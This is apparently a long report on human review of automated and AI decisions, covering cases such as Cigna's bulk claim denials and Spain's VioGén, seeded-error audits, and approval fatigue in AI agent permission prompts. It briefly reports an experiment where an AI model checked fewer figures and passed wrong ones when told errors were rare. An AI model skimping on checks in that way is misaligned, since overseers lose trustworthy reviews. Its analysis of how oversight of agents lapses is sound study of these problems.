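Cigna's costs explain why nobody opened the files. Former executives said that an ordinary refusal, with a nurse and a doctor reading the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars, so it had been simpler to pay for cheap tests. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PXDX list. It estimated that this would lead to 17,800 more refusals a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 a claim, which was less than a proper review of each would have cost.

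Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PXDX speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that nobody goes without care, because the review takes place after treatment. It also called the description of its process a "mischaracterization", according to Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*. It declined to explain what its doctors did with each claim.

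Patients could appeal, but Cigna expected only about 5% to do so. ProPublica later reported that Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers had warned the company in a letter that customers might be paying for care their insurance should cover. According to The Hospitalist, two customers sued in California, arguing that Cigna had not given claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require.

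### Working out the time

Before hiring reviewers, a deployer can calculate how much time they will need. At 15 minutes a file, an official who reads for six hours a day can check 24 files. The benefits agency's 10,000 files would therefore take about 417 working days, or roughly two officials working full-time for a year. If the agency employs only one, she will have about seven and a half minutes per file, even if its policy sets a longer time.

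Reviewers may also use their time badly if nobody tells them what to look for. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked computer scientists and psychologists to oversee a language model that had graded students' answers. The participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier looking for the kinds of answer the model tended to grade wrongly, or concentrating on borderline grades. The study consisted of four small workshops on participants' experience of the work, so it does not show which approach catches more errors.

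### Poland's job centres

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. A member of staff interviewed each person and entered the answers, and the software scored each entry from 0 to 8, according to GISWatch. Questions that sounded open had a fixed list of answers. The one about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22, according to HIIG, a German internet research institute. The software put 2% of people in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third, which offered the least help. Single mothers, disabled people and people in rural areas were more likely to be placed in the third profile, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*.

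The advisers who conducted the interviews were well placed to catch mistakes. They had met each person and heard things that did not fit any of the 22 answers, and they had formal authority to change the profile. Yet they changed fewer than one in 100 profiles, according to Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights group.

Overrides were this rare even though the job centres did not think the software was nearly always right. In an official evaluation, 44% of them called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. EDPS attributes the lack of overrides to heavy workloads, too little training and unclear rules about when to intervene. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. The government also kept the scoring rules secret, according to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*,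 so an adviser who doubted a profile could not easily find out which answer had produced it.

*How Context Matters*, a study of the same system, criticises earlier research for concentrating on the psychological reasons people over-rely on software. It found that policy, the organisation, professional norms and the technology all affected whether advisers could oversee the profiling. An agency that sees few overrides should therefore look at what its managers say about overriding before it trains reviewers on automation bias.

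The country's human rights commissioner challenged the system in the Constitutional Court, mainly because parliament had not set out in law which data the system could use. Job centres stopped using it in 2019. The legal objection would have applied even if advisers had corrected every wrong profile.

### What employees think the organisation wants

Managers can prevent overrides without forbidding them. The EU's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment, summarised by the EDPS, with about 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some saw recommendations from an AI system, either a version designed to reduce bias or an uncorrected one, and others saw none. Participants were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. They also tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, even when the company had only implied what those interests were.

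Reviewers in the experiment had a difficult task, because discrimination often becomes visible only across many decisions and a reviewer judges one at a time. A loan officer who turns down one woman on a system's advice may have no way to know that the system turns down too many women, so someone else has to check the totals. But the finding about company interests would apply to any kind of error. At the benefits agency, an official who hears every month about the cost of wrong approvals, and never about wrong refusals, will start to favour refusing. Targets for the number of debt notices put similar pressure on Robodebt's staff.

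To remove the penalty for overrides, the agency would have to stop ranking reviewers by speed and treating a high override rate as a fault. Rewarding overrides would be no better, because reviewers could improve their figures by changing correct decisions. A manager can judge a reviewer fairly only by comparing the reviewer's decisions with careful decisions on the same files.

### Spain's police risk scores

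When a woman in Spain reports violence by a partner or former partner, a police officer fills in a form and software called VioGén estimates the risk that he will attack her again. The result determines her protection, from occasional follow-up calls to 24-hour surveillance. Officers accept the software's rating about 95% of the time, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation. The figure may be old, since Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) takes it from research published in 2014.

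Lobna Hemid's case shows that an officer deciding whether to accept a rating may lack important information. In January 2022 her husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack, and that night an officer near Madrid answered 35 yes-or-no questions about her. Hemid was tired and wanted to go home. Her neighbours had heard her screams, but they told the Times that the police never interviewed them. VioGén rated her risk as low, and the police accepted the rating. Her husband killed her seven weeks later.

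At Cigna, the evidence was in a file that nobody opened, but in Hemid's case much of the evidence was never recorded. The officer who can override VioGén also enters its data, so if an interview goes badly, the officer and the software are missing the same facts.

A second reviewer may not help if they rely on the first result. In 2016 VioGén rated Stefany González Escarraman's risk as negligible, the lowest level. The next day she went to a judge with a swollen black eye and asked for a restraining order. The judge refused, citing the VioGén score and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later. In 2020 her family won a case against the state for failing to assess her risk and protect her adequately.

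The Times found the risk ratings of 98 women whose partners or former partners had killed them. The software had rated 55 of the women (56%) at negligible or low risk, compared with about 83% of all active cases in 2024. The women who died were therefore less likely to have such a low rating than women in the system generally, though the comparison is rough because the deaths and the active cases come from different years. It suggests that the ratings carry information about danger, but not enough for an officer to treat a low rating as reassurance.

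The interior ministry argued that homicide is too rare to predict accurately, and that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment or involved a different partner. It credited VioGén with helping to reduce repeat attacks from 40% of cases to about 15%. The ministry has not let outsiders audit the algorithm. Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, offered to do so confidentially and for free, but the ministry did not accept.

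The 95% figure cannot show whether officers review the ratings carefully. Checking that would require the ministry to publish which ratings officers changed and what happened to the women whose ratings they left alone. Workload gives some reason for concern. In some places, one officer is responsible for more than 100 women, and Eticas cites research suggesting that officers question the software less as their workload grows. Raising a rating also creates more work for colleagues, who have to provide the patrols.

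### What Spain changed

The government introduced a new version, VioGén 2, which can no longer rate a woman as facing no risk and requires more information about her, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). Officials called VioGén 2 a long-planned update. A new police protocol followed on 1 July 2025, according to Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy and Democratic Memory's *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (2025).

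The protocol, Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), combines earlier police instructions on gender violence. It tells officers making the first assessment to try to check what they hear against several sources, including witnesses and relatives, and to answer "don't know" as rarely as possible. They can redo this assessment for up to 72 hours as they learn more. After seeing the rating, they may raise it because of signs the form does not cover.

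The protocol has no comparable provision for lowering a rating. This limit is sensible because a rating that is too low can lead to a woman's death, and it protects women from officers who do not take them seriously. But a rating the officer considers too high continues to take up patrols that another woman may need, until a later assessment lowers it.

It is too early to say whether the changes have worked. In March 2026 the regional government of Madrid asked for a review of the new risk assessments because three of the last four women murdered in the region had low risk ratings, according to Comunidad de Madrid (2026). Four cases are too few to measure the system's accuracy, but they are a good reason to examine how officers reached those ratings.

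### Experts who followed wrong advice

Experienced professionals may not notice a bad recommendation without much help. In a 2023 experiment that the EDPS cites, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate how suspicious each looked. Each image had a rating beside it that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten of these ratings were correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

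When the suggested rating was correct, the least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly and the most experienced 82%. When it was wrong, those figures fell to about 20% and 46%, so experience gave only partial protection. Radiologists in clinics rarely work with a system that errs so often, and no patient depended on these answers, so the size of the effect could be different in practice.

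Explanations can make reviewers' decisions worse. In another experiment, 220 clinicians read written descriptions of patients with depression and chose treatments. Some descriptions came with a recommendation from a machine-learning system and some form of explanation. According to EDPS, clinicians chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with an explanation that was limited but easy to understand. Such an explanation gives reasons why the system might be right but no fact that would show it was wrong.

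### The call screeners who noticed

Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, take calls about suspected abuse or neglect and decide whether the county should investigate. Software gives them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on county records about the people involved. For a time, a technical fault made some scores too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. They found that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

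These workers had evidence that the software lacked. They knew what the caller had alleged, which the score did not take into account, and could look up the family's history themselves. They had also made such decisions before the county introduced the tool, so they had not learned the job from its scores. The radiologists in the mammography experiment, by contrast, had only the image that the AI system had supposedly read.

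The comparison between the two studies is imperfect. In Allegheny County, the wrong scores were not randomly assigned, and "wrong" meant different from the corrected score, which is itself only a prediction. Workers also followed some of the wrong scores. Still, they were making real decisions with serious consequences, and the study is the best evidence that people can resist a system's mistakes. The Polish advisers also had independent evidence, from their interviews, so the contrast suggests that such evidence is of little use when managers discourage people from acting on it.

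### A tool that makes checking easier

Independent evidence is often in the file already, but a reviewer may need an hour to find it. Worledge and colleagues designed their assistant for the Los Angeles court to address this problem. For each legal requirement, a language model first picks out relevant passages and tables in the case file. The program looks for each passage in the original documents and discards any it cannot find. The model writes a recommendation only after this check, with citations that the reviewer can follow to the highlighted words on the page.

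To test the assistant, the researchers gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training and randomly assigned them to work with or without it. Each student reviewed 12 debt cases, with up to ten minutes for each. Those who had the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and about 26% faster. They sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on a point that students working alone got right, but they caught most of the assistant's mistakes.

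The assistant helped most when students would otherwise have had to search many pages for one fact. For example, they made 62% fewer errors when checking the balance the original lender had written off. On a requirement that mainly involved comparing the amounts in two documents, errors fell by only 5%, which could easily be chance.

The results are less certain for the most serious defects, because there were few of them. In 11 of each group's reviews, the case had a fault that should have prevented judgment. Students with the assistant rejected the case in nine of these reviews, and students without it did so in eight. In another 18 of each group's reviews, the award should have been smaller. Students with the assistant noticed this in 17, and students without it noticed in 11. Both groups had an explicit list of requirements and more than twice the four minutes that court attorneys have,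 so the trial does not show how the assistant would perform under the court's normal conditions.

Citations let a benefits official confirm what the assistant found, but they don't direct her to documents it overlooked. If the assistant misses a claimant's letter about her late husband's contributions, the refusal may be wrong even though every citation is accurate. The official needs the complete file, and enough time to look beyond the highlighted passages in at least some cases.

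### Arranging the review

The agency could ask officials to decide each claim before they see the software's answer. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher who studies how AI influences people's decisions, recommended this for VioGén in comments to the Times. This keeps the software's answer from shaping the official's first reading, but the official then has to do all the work, and the agency saves no time. A compromise would be to hide the answer in one file out of ten. The EDPS's 2026 checklist for EU institutions similarly suggests periodically testing how reviewers decide without the system, which would also help them keep their skills.

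Requiring written reasons only for disagreement can push reviewers towards agreement. If confirming a refusal takes one click and justifying a decision to overturn it takes ten minutes, an official who is behind on her work has a strong reason to confirm. Asking for a reason in both cases removes this difference, though she may soon paste in the same sentence every time. The agency could make this harder by asking her to name the document that settled the claim. None of these experiments tested such a rule, so the agency should try it on part of its caseload first.

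The checklist recommends that more than one person independently oversee decisions with legal or other serious effects, and that the organisation have a way to settle disagreements between them. If each of two officials catches 60% of errors, and their mistakes are unrelated, at least one of them will catch 84%. But each may also wrongly object to some correct decisions, and a third person must then spend time on those. In practice the officials' mistakes are seldom unrelated, because both read the same file and may share the same habits. If the second official can see what the first decided, as the judge could in Escarraman's case, the agency may be paying for a second review that only repeats the first.

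The checklist suggests a maximum workload for each shift, no other tasks during review, and breaks after demanding decisions. The Cigna and Poland cases support having a cap, but neither they nor the experiments show where to set it. The benefits agency could start with 24 files a day and lower the number if officials miss more errors in the afternoon than in the morning.

The EDPS presents the checklist as a self-assessment tool and does not cite evidence for each item. Its advice to plant anomalies among real cases has some support from the visual-search experiments, in which bursts of common targets helped people find rare ones. The evidence for training reviewers about automation bias is weaker, since training has not stopped people from missing rare errors. The checklist also recommends plain-language summaries of the system's reasoning, but the study of 220 clinicians suggests these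 can mislead. Summaries linked to source documents, like those in the Los Angeles trial, are a better choice.

It also calls for a confidence score beside each output, which may help a reviewer decide how to divide her time but will not reveal errors the system makes with high confidence. Finally, it recommends reporting the frequency of overrides to management. That figure helps identify a team that never disagrees with the system, as in Poland, but it becomes harmful once a manager makes it a target.

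### Green's case against relying on reviewers

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) doubts that better conditions can make this kind of review work. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He found that policymakers justify such rules by appealing to rights and dignity but rarely cite evidence that reviewers protect either. Most research suggests that people cannot reliably do what these policies require.

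His second objection is that officials who believe in the safeguard anyway can adopt an inaccurate or unfair system without fixing it, because a person will check its decisions. If the system then harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer. Agudo made a similar complaint about VioGén, that the system gets the credit when it succeeds, while the people who should have been monitoring it get the blame when it fails.

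Green would allow government algorithms, but he wants institutions to do the main work of oversight before a system starts. An agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and abandon the algorithm if it violates basic rights or is untrustworthy. If the agency wants people to review the output, it would have to show evidence that they can do so effectively and that the algorithm improves their decisions. It would then publish this justification, and could not use the system until the public had reviewed it and a democratic process had approved it.

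This proposal would have required Poland's government to reveal its scoring rules, and Spain's to show how often officers correct a rating that is too low. It would not have applied to Cigna, which is a private company, but Cigna would have struggled to publicly defend a review lasting 1.2 seconds.

The best reply to Green is that people's failures depend heavily on the conditions they work under. Allegheny County's screeners noticed faulty scores, and the law students caught most of their assistant's mistakes. A reviewer can also help a person whose problem no institution foresaw. A committee that approved INSS's software might have read its rules carefully and still not known that a register listed one woman in the northeast as a man. Democratic approval can also fail, because elected politicians can want a bad system. Australia's ministers kept defending Robodebt long after public criticism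 began.

This reply does not refute Green's argument about the burden of proof. An agency cannot assume from two encouraging studies, in which reviewers had good evidence and time to use it, that its own staff will do as well with less. Green's proposal allows human review wherever an agency can show that it works. The benefits agency could provide that evidence before the launch by giving its officials a few hundred old claims with known errors, under the workload they will have afterwards, and publishing how many errors they found.

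## Measuring how many wrong decisions get through

Before the launch, the benefits agency can test officials on old claims to see how they perform. Once the system is deciding new claims, nobody has a list of the wrong decisions to check their work against. The override rate, the share of the system's decisions that officials change, is the easiest figure to collect, but on its own it is almost useless for measuring errors.

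### What an override rate leaves out

If officials change one decision in a thousand, the system may be nearly always right, or the officials may not be reading the files. A higher override rate is just as ambiguous. Suppose the system gets 2,000 of 100,000 claims wrong, and officials read every claim and override 2,000 decisions. The override rate is 2% whichever decisions they change. If they change only the wrong ones, no errors remain. If they correct 800 errors and change 1,200 right decisions, the agency ends the year with 2,400 wrong decisions. If they pick 2,000 files at random, they correct about 40 errors and the agency ends with about 3,920 wrong decisions.

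To tell these cases apart, the agency has to measure the officials' catch rate and false override rate separately.

### When review adds more errors than it removes

Suppose officials catch only 40% of errors, instead of the 60% assumed earlier, and wrongly change 1% of right decisions. They correct 800 of the 2,000 errors, leaving 1,200, but introduce 980 new ones, for a total of 2,180. The agency has paid for 100,000 reviews and ended up with more errors than it started with. Its override rate would be 1.8%, close to the 2% that flawless officials would produce.

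Review reduces the number of errors only if

catch rate × 2,000 > false override rate × 98,000

Dividing both sides by 2,000 shows that the catch rate must be more than 49 times the false override rate. Officials who wrongly change 1% of right decisions have to catch more than 49% of the errors to correct more decisions than they spoil. If they wrongly change 2%, they have to catch more than 98%. Above about 2.04%, even catching every error would not be enough.

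The number 49 is the system's ratio of right decisions to wrong ones. Among the riskiest 10% of claims, the system gets 12% wrong, so the ratio is only about seven. Reading those claims, the same officials would remove 480 errors and add 88. If the agency bought a system that got only 1% of claims wrong and had the officials read every claim, they would remove 400 errors and add 990. Officials therefore need to be more careful about overriding the system as it improves.

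This count treats all errors as equally bad. When officials read only refusals, there are 29 right decisions for each wrong one. If the agency considers a wrongful refusal five times as bad as a wrongful payment, the catch rate needs to be about six times the false override rate instead of 29 times.

Review also takes time that officials could spend on something else. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) proposes a break-even price for AI tools that save time but let more errors through, and the same idea works for review. At a 60% catch rate, reading every claim takes 25,000 hours and removes 220 errors, or about 114 hours per error. Reading the riskiest 10% takes 2,500 hours and removes 632 errors, or about four hours per error. The agency can then ask whether a typical error costs it and the claimant more than that much staff time.

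### Planting known errors

An agency can measure the catch rate with seeded errors. It takes a claim whose correct answer it already knows, attaches a wrong decision and puts the file in an official's queue. It records whether she changes the decision, and withdraws the file before a decision letter goes out. The agency should also plant some decisions it knows to be right, because an official who overrode everything would catch every seeded error.

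If officials catch 20 of 50 seeded errors, the estimated catch rate is 40%, but chance has a large effect in a test this small. The 95% interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result, runs from about 28% to 54%. If the false override rate is 1%, the break-even catch rate of 49% falls inside that range, so the agency still wouldn't know whether review helps. The agency would need about 370 seeded errors to narrow the range to five points on either side of the estimate.

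Airports have used this method for years. Software adds the X-ray image of a knife, gun or bomb to some passengers' bags, and the security officer presses a button if she suspects a threat. She learns at once whether the image was planted. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted images that 728 officers at a European airport saw over four years. Officers who caught more planted images were also more likely to catch real prohibited items that testers tried to smuggle through. This is good evidence that seeded errors can measure a skill that matters in real work.

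The researchers also asked how many planted images are needed to compare officers. About 100 gave a reliability of 0.7, provided the images were hard enough. At that level, 70% of the variation in officers' scores reflects real differences between them and the rest is chance. Experts on testing recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person, and ideally above 0.9. Reaching 0.8 would take roughly 170 images and reaching 0.9 roughly 390, according to the formula that Buser and colleagues found to fit their data.

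The airport planted images in 2.9% of bags. At that rate, a benefits official who reads 24 files a day would need about 29 working weeks to see 100 planted errors. The agency can therefore measure how well its whole team performs long before it can fairly judge one official.

### Why seeded errors can flatter reviewers

Anyone who plants an error must be sure that it is an error, which favours errors that can be proved from the file. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tested 12 people with teaching experience on an AI system that scores educational videos from 1 to 5 on points such as factual accuracy. The experts first scored the videos themselves, then saw the AI's scores and said how far they agreed with each. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They told the experts that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had planted errors.

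The experts caught 44% of the 26 planted errors and objected to 10% of the scores that were about right. They caught 29% of the errors when the planted score was two points off, 41% at three points and 55% at four. A deployer could therefore nearly double its apparent catch rate just by planting bigger errors. The researchers also discarded errors that nobody could verify from the video alone. An agency that did the same would never test its officials on a case like Josélia de Brito's, in which the software applied its rule correctly to a register that listed her sex incorrectly.

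At these rates, if officials at the benefits agency acted on every objection, they would correct 880 errors and add 9,800. Review with a 44% catch rate and a 10% false override rate reduces errors only if the system is wrong more than about 18% of the time. But scoring a video is more subjective than deciding a pension claim, and a single researcher, who had seen the AI's comments, set the scores treated as correct.

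Objecting to an error is also different from correcting it. After seeing a planted error, the experts changed their own score only 21% of the time. That was often sensible, because they had scored the video before seeing the AI's answer and could keep their own score. At the agency, however, the system's decision takes effect unless the official changes it. A seeded error should therefore count as caught only if the final decision is right, whether or not the official noted doubts in the file.

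Knowing about the test can also improve results. The airport's officers knew that planted images measured their performance, and in an earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite, officers thought about a third of such images looked unrealistic. An official may likewise recognise a seeded claim by an odd reference number. Planting many errors also makes errors more common than usual, and people find common targets more easily than rare ones. The agency can reduce these problems by reusing real errors from past audits and planting only a few at a time, but the test will still omit kinds of error that nobody has found.

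### Deciding a sample of claims again

An audit sample can include errors nobody thought to plant. The agency draws files at random after officials have finished with them, and auditors decide each claim again. They should not see what the system or the official decided, because either decision could influence theirs. The agency then compares all three decisions.

If officials catch 40% of errors and wrongly change 1% of right decisions, a sample of 3,000 claims would look roughly like this:

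| Auditors' finding | Official kept the decision | Official changed it |
|---|---|---|
| System was wrong | 36 | 24 |
| System was right | 2,911 | 29 |

The system made 60 errors, and there were 65 after review. Reviewers caught 24 of the 60, or 40%, with a 95% interval of about 29% to 53%. That is hardly more precise than the result from 50 seeded errors, but the audit takes 3,000 hours at an hour a file. Seeded errors take much less work, while the audit gives a more realistic catch rate, so the agency could run seeded tests all year and use an annual audit to check whether the seeded errors are too easy to catch.

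A sample of this size cannot show whether review reduces errors or adds to them, because the difference between 60 and 65 errors could easily be chance. Comparing reviewed claims with unreviewed ones would be even less practical, because the agency would need to audit roughly 100,000 of each to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 2.18%.

A much smaller sample is enough if auditors look only at overrides. In a yes-or-no decision, review reduces errors exactly when more than half of the overrides are right. In this example, 800 of the 1,780 overrides (45%) are right. A random sample of 400 would include about 180 right ones, with an interval from about 40% to just under 50%. This test misses the errors that officials left alone, so it can show that review is harmful but not how many wrong decisions still get through. It also needs adjusting for decisions about amounts, since an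 official can replace one wrong figure with another.

When a system reaches a result in several steps, auditors who check only the final answer will miss errors along the way. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, replayed medical cases to seven AI systems, which recommended tests and treatments as new results arrived. No patient received the recommendations. In the cases from one hospital, 55% of the runs that ended with an acceptable diagnosis included a decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm.

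They also tested what happened after someone pointed out a system's first error. The system fixed 25% of the errors when it was told only to reconsider, and 74% when the person explained the problem and the right action. But a new, unrelated safety problem appeared within the next two steps after 30% of the explained corrections, compared with 20% of the bare rejections. A catch rate measured only up to the correction would miss those problems.

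### How many claims to audit

A system may still make errors even if auditors find none in a sample. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n claims is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so auditors who find nothing wrong in 300 claims can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%.

Lijo uses this rule to work out when someone could stop checking an AI system's drafts. In his example, finding an error in a draft that has one takes five minutes on average and repairing it takes another ten, while an error that gets through takes up 600 minutes. Checking stops being worthwhile when the error rate falls below 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. To show with 95% confidence that a system is that accurate, someone would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors.

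A reviewer who stops too early will look efficient, because time records don't show missed errors. In Lijo's experiment, an AI model reviewed short business briefs by checking their figures against company filings. When told that the error rate was a tenth of its true value, the model checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when told the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. The result is a warning for agencies that use models to check other models, but it isn't direct evidence of how officials behave.

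Estimating an error rate takes more files than showing that it is low. To estimate a rate of about 2% to within half a percentage point, the agency needs

n = 1.96² × 0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 0.005² ≈ 3,000 claims

where 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. A sample of 1,000 with 20 errors would leave a range from about 1.3% to 3.1%, or between 1,300 and 3,100 wrong decisions a year.

The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, tells organisations in *Human review* to document their sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and tolerance. They should do this before they see any results. Otherwise a manager who dislikes a 3% error rate could set the tolerance afterwards to allow it.

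### Small groups need their own sample

A sample large enough to estimate the agency's overall error rate may be far too small to estimate the rate for a small group of claimants. Suppose 1% of claimants, or 1,000 people a year, have worked abroad, and the national register often lacks their foreign contributions. The system gets 10% of their claims wrong, five times its overall rate. These claims account for 100 of the agency's 2,000 errors, so correcting all 100 would lower the overall error rate only from 2% to 1.9%.

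A random sample of 3,000 claims would include about 30 from this group, with perhaps three errors. By chance, there might be only one error, which would not be unusual if the error rate were 2%. Even if the auditors found no errors in those 30 claims, the group's error rate could still be as high as 10% under the 3/n rule.

The agency should therefore draw a separate sample of perhaps 300 claims from people who have worked abroad. Auditors would find about 30 errors, giving an interval for the error rate of roughly 7% to 14%, clearly above the overall rate. Adding these claims to the main sample without weighting them would make the system look worse than it is. Each of the 300 represents about 3.3 claims, while each of 3,000 claims drawn from everyone else represents 33. If the auditors find 30 errors in the small sample and 58 in the large one, the estimate for the whole agency is 30 ×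 3.3 + 58 × 33, or about 2,000 errors, a rate of about 2%. Without the weights, 88 errors in 3,300 claims would give a rate of 2.7%.

### When auditors disagree

These calculations assume that auditors are always right. Chen and colleagues had ten people with clinical backgrounds judge whether each of the same 50 errors by AI systems could have caused moderate or severe harm. Their agreement was 0.16 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The seriousness of an error is harder to judge than whether a pension claim meets the rules, but an agency that ranks its errors by harm should expect similar disagreement.

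When a system is usually right, even a small amount of auditor error can distort its measured error rate. If auditors wrongly fault 1% of the 2,940 right decisions in a sample of 3,000, they add 29 false errors to the 60 real ones, and the agency will report an error rate of 3% instead of 2%.

For their main results, Chen and colleagues had three people rate each decision independently and took the middle score. A senior physician settled cases where the scores were far apart and reviewed a random tenth of the rest. The benefits agency could have a second auditor make a blind decision on every claim the first marked wrong and on some of those marked right. A senior official would settle any disagreements. The agency should also publish how often the auditors disagreed.

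Replacing the auditors with an AI model would save time, but its ratings would need checking too. The model in this study rated 50% of decisions potentially unsafe, whereas the clinicians' rate was 23.5%. The researchers used the model's ratings to choose which cases the clinicians should read, then based the published rates on the clinicians' answers.

### Do people improve on the system?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and 2023, that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. In nearly all the experiments, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

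Combining a person with an AI beat either alone when the person was the better of the two, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In a bird identification experiment with the same set-up and an equally accurate AI, people were right 81% of the time on their own and 90% with the AI's help. The researchers suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves.

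Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI and found the same pattern. They covered 420 papers and used AI agents for most of the work. People did better with AI than without it, by 0.53 standard deviations, but people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI alone. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work.

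On these averages, the benefits agency should expect review to make its decisions less accurate, since its system gets 2% of claims wrong and its officials used to get 4% wrong. However, the experiments varied enormously, and most asked people to judge every case with the AI's advice. They are much weaker evidence about officials who read only the riskiest files, or who have documents the system didn't have.

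### Judges who overrode an algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 bail cases in an American city. An algorithm recommended whether to release or jail each defendant, and judges could ignore it. The 62 judges overrode 18% of the recommendations.

The researchers compared the defendants each judge had released with those the algorithm would have released if it had freed the same proportion. This way, a judge would not look worse just for being stricter or more lenient than the algorithm. As in the New York bail study, they had to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released, but here they based the estimates on judges who had released nearly everyone with similar scores.

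Judges' overrides of the algorithm raised the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Around 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% would have done better by choosing at random whom to override.

An override rate could not have identified the better judges, because both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar defendants. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money problems, while the weaker judges said they gave more weight to demographic facts such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to unrelated cases, jailing more low-risk defendants after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

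Angelova and colleagues warn that their estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to identify the best 10%, even with hundreds of cases each, so a court couldn't reliably let only those judges override. The judges also worked under poor conditions, usually deciding from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. Allegheny County's call screeners, who resisted faulty scores, had much more information. The bail study is strong evidence against assuming that overrides help, but it doesn't show that the same judges would do as badly with more time and better information.

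### Testing again after the first week

Trials of algorithmic assistance are usually short. In the 274 randomised trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, the typical participant made 28 decisions. An official at the benefits agency who reads 24 files a day would pass that number on her second morning. Three-quarters of the trials also took place in laboratories or used written cases, so mistakes in them harmed nobody.

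Wang and Baiocchi separate the effect of first seeing a system's advice from the effect of getting used to it. Suppose the advice makes officials five percentage points more accurate at first, but after six months they have stopped reading carefully and lose seven points. They are now two points less accurate than they would have been without the system, but a trial that ended after 28 files would have shown a gain of five points.

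They suggest detecting such a decline by starting different people on the tool at different times and later taking it away from some of them. If officials who lose the tool then do worse than colleagues who never had it, they have probably lost some skill. The agency could do this as it introduces the system office by office. It would give every office seeded errors of the same difficulty in the first month, after six months and after a year.

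## Overseeing systems that act faster than people can review

An official at the benefits agency can check 24 files a day because the agency holds each file until she has read it. AI agents leave much less time for review. An agent that collects missing documents might search a register, open a claimant's letters, write to an employer and update the file, and each step affects the next. If it takes 40 steps per claim and handles 10,000 claims a year, it takes 400,000 steps a year. An official who spent ten seconds on each step would need about 185 working days, and ten seconds is too short to find out much. Armies have a similar difficulty when software proposes targets faster than officers can examine them.

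### How an agent asks permission

An agent consists of a language model and a program that handles the model's requests. After the user describes a task, the model generates a request to use a tool, for example to edit a file, run a command or send an email. The program checks the request against its rules, then carries out the action, refuses it, or shows the user a short description with buttons to allow or deny it. The model receives the result and makes its next request. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times in one task.

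Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, asks the user for approval by default before it runs a command or changes a file.

### Why people stop reading the prompts

Claude Code users accept 93% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Like any override rate, this figure is ambiguous, and users' accounts of their own habits are more informative. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission requests, 48% believed they read them carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers suspect the true share is higher.

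This loss of attention under repeated requests is called approval fatigue. One interviewee said that reading every request was exhausting. Another said that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a faster tool. A third had worried about permissions at first, but stopped caring once the requests all looked alike. The researchers recruited participants through professional contacts and social media, so the percentages may not hold for programmers in general.

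Mitchell and colleagues point out that the person approving an agent's steps is usually also the person who wants the task finished. They add that people make routine decisions quickly and by habit, and don't easily switch to careful analysis mid-task. However, 77% of users in the survey said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, though this helps only if they can tell from a request that it is dangerous.

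### What a prompt leaves out

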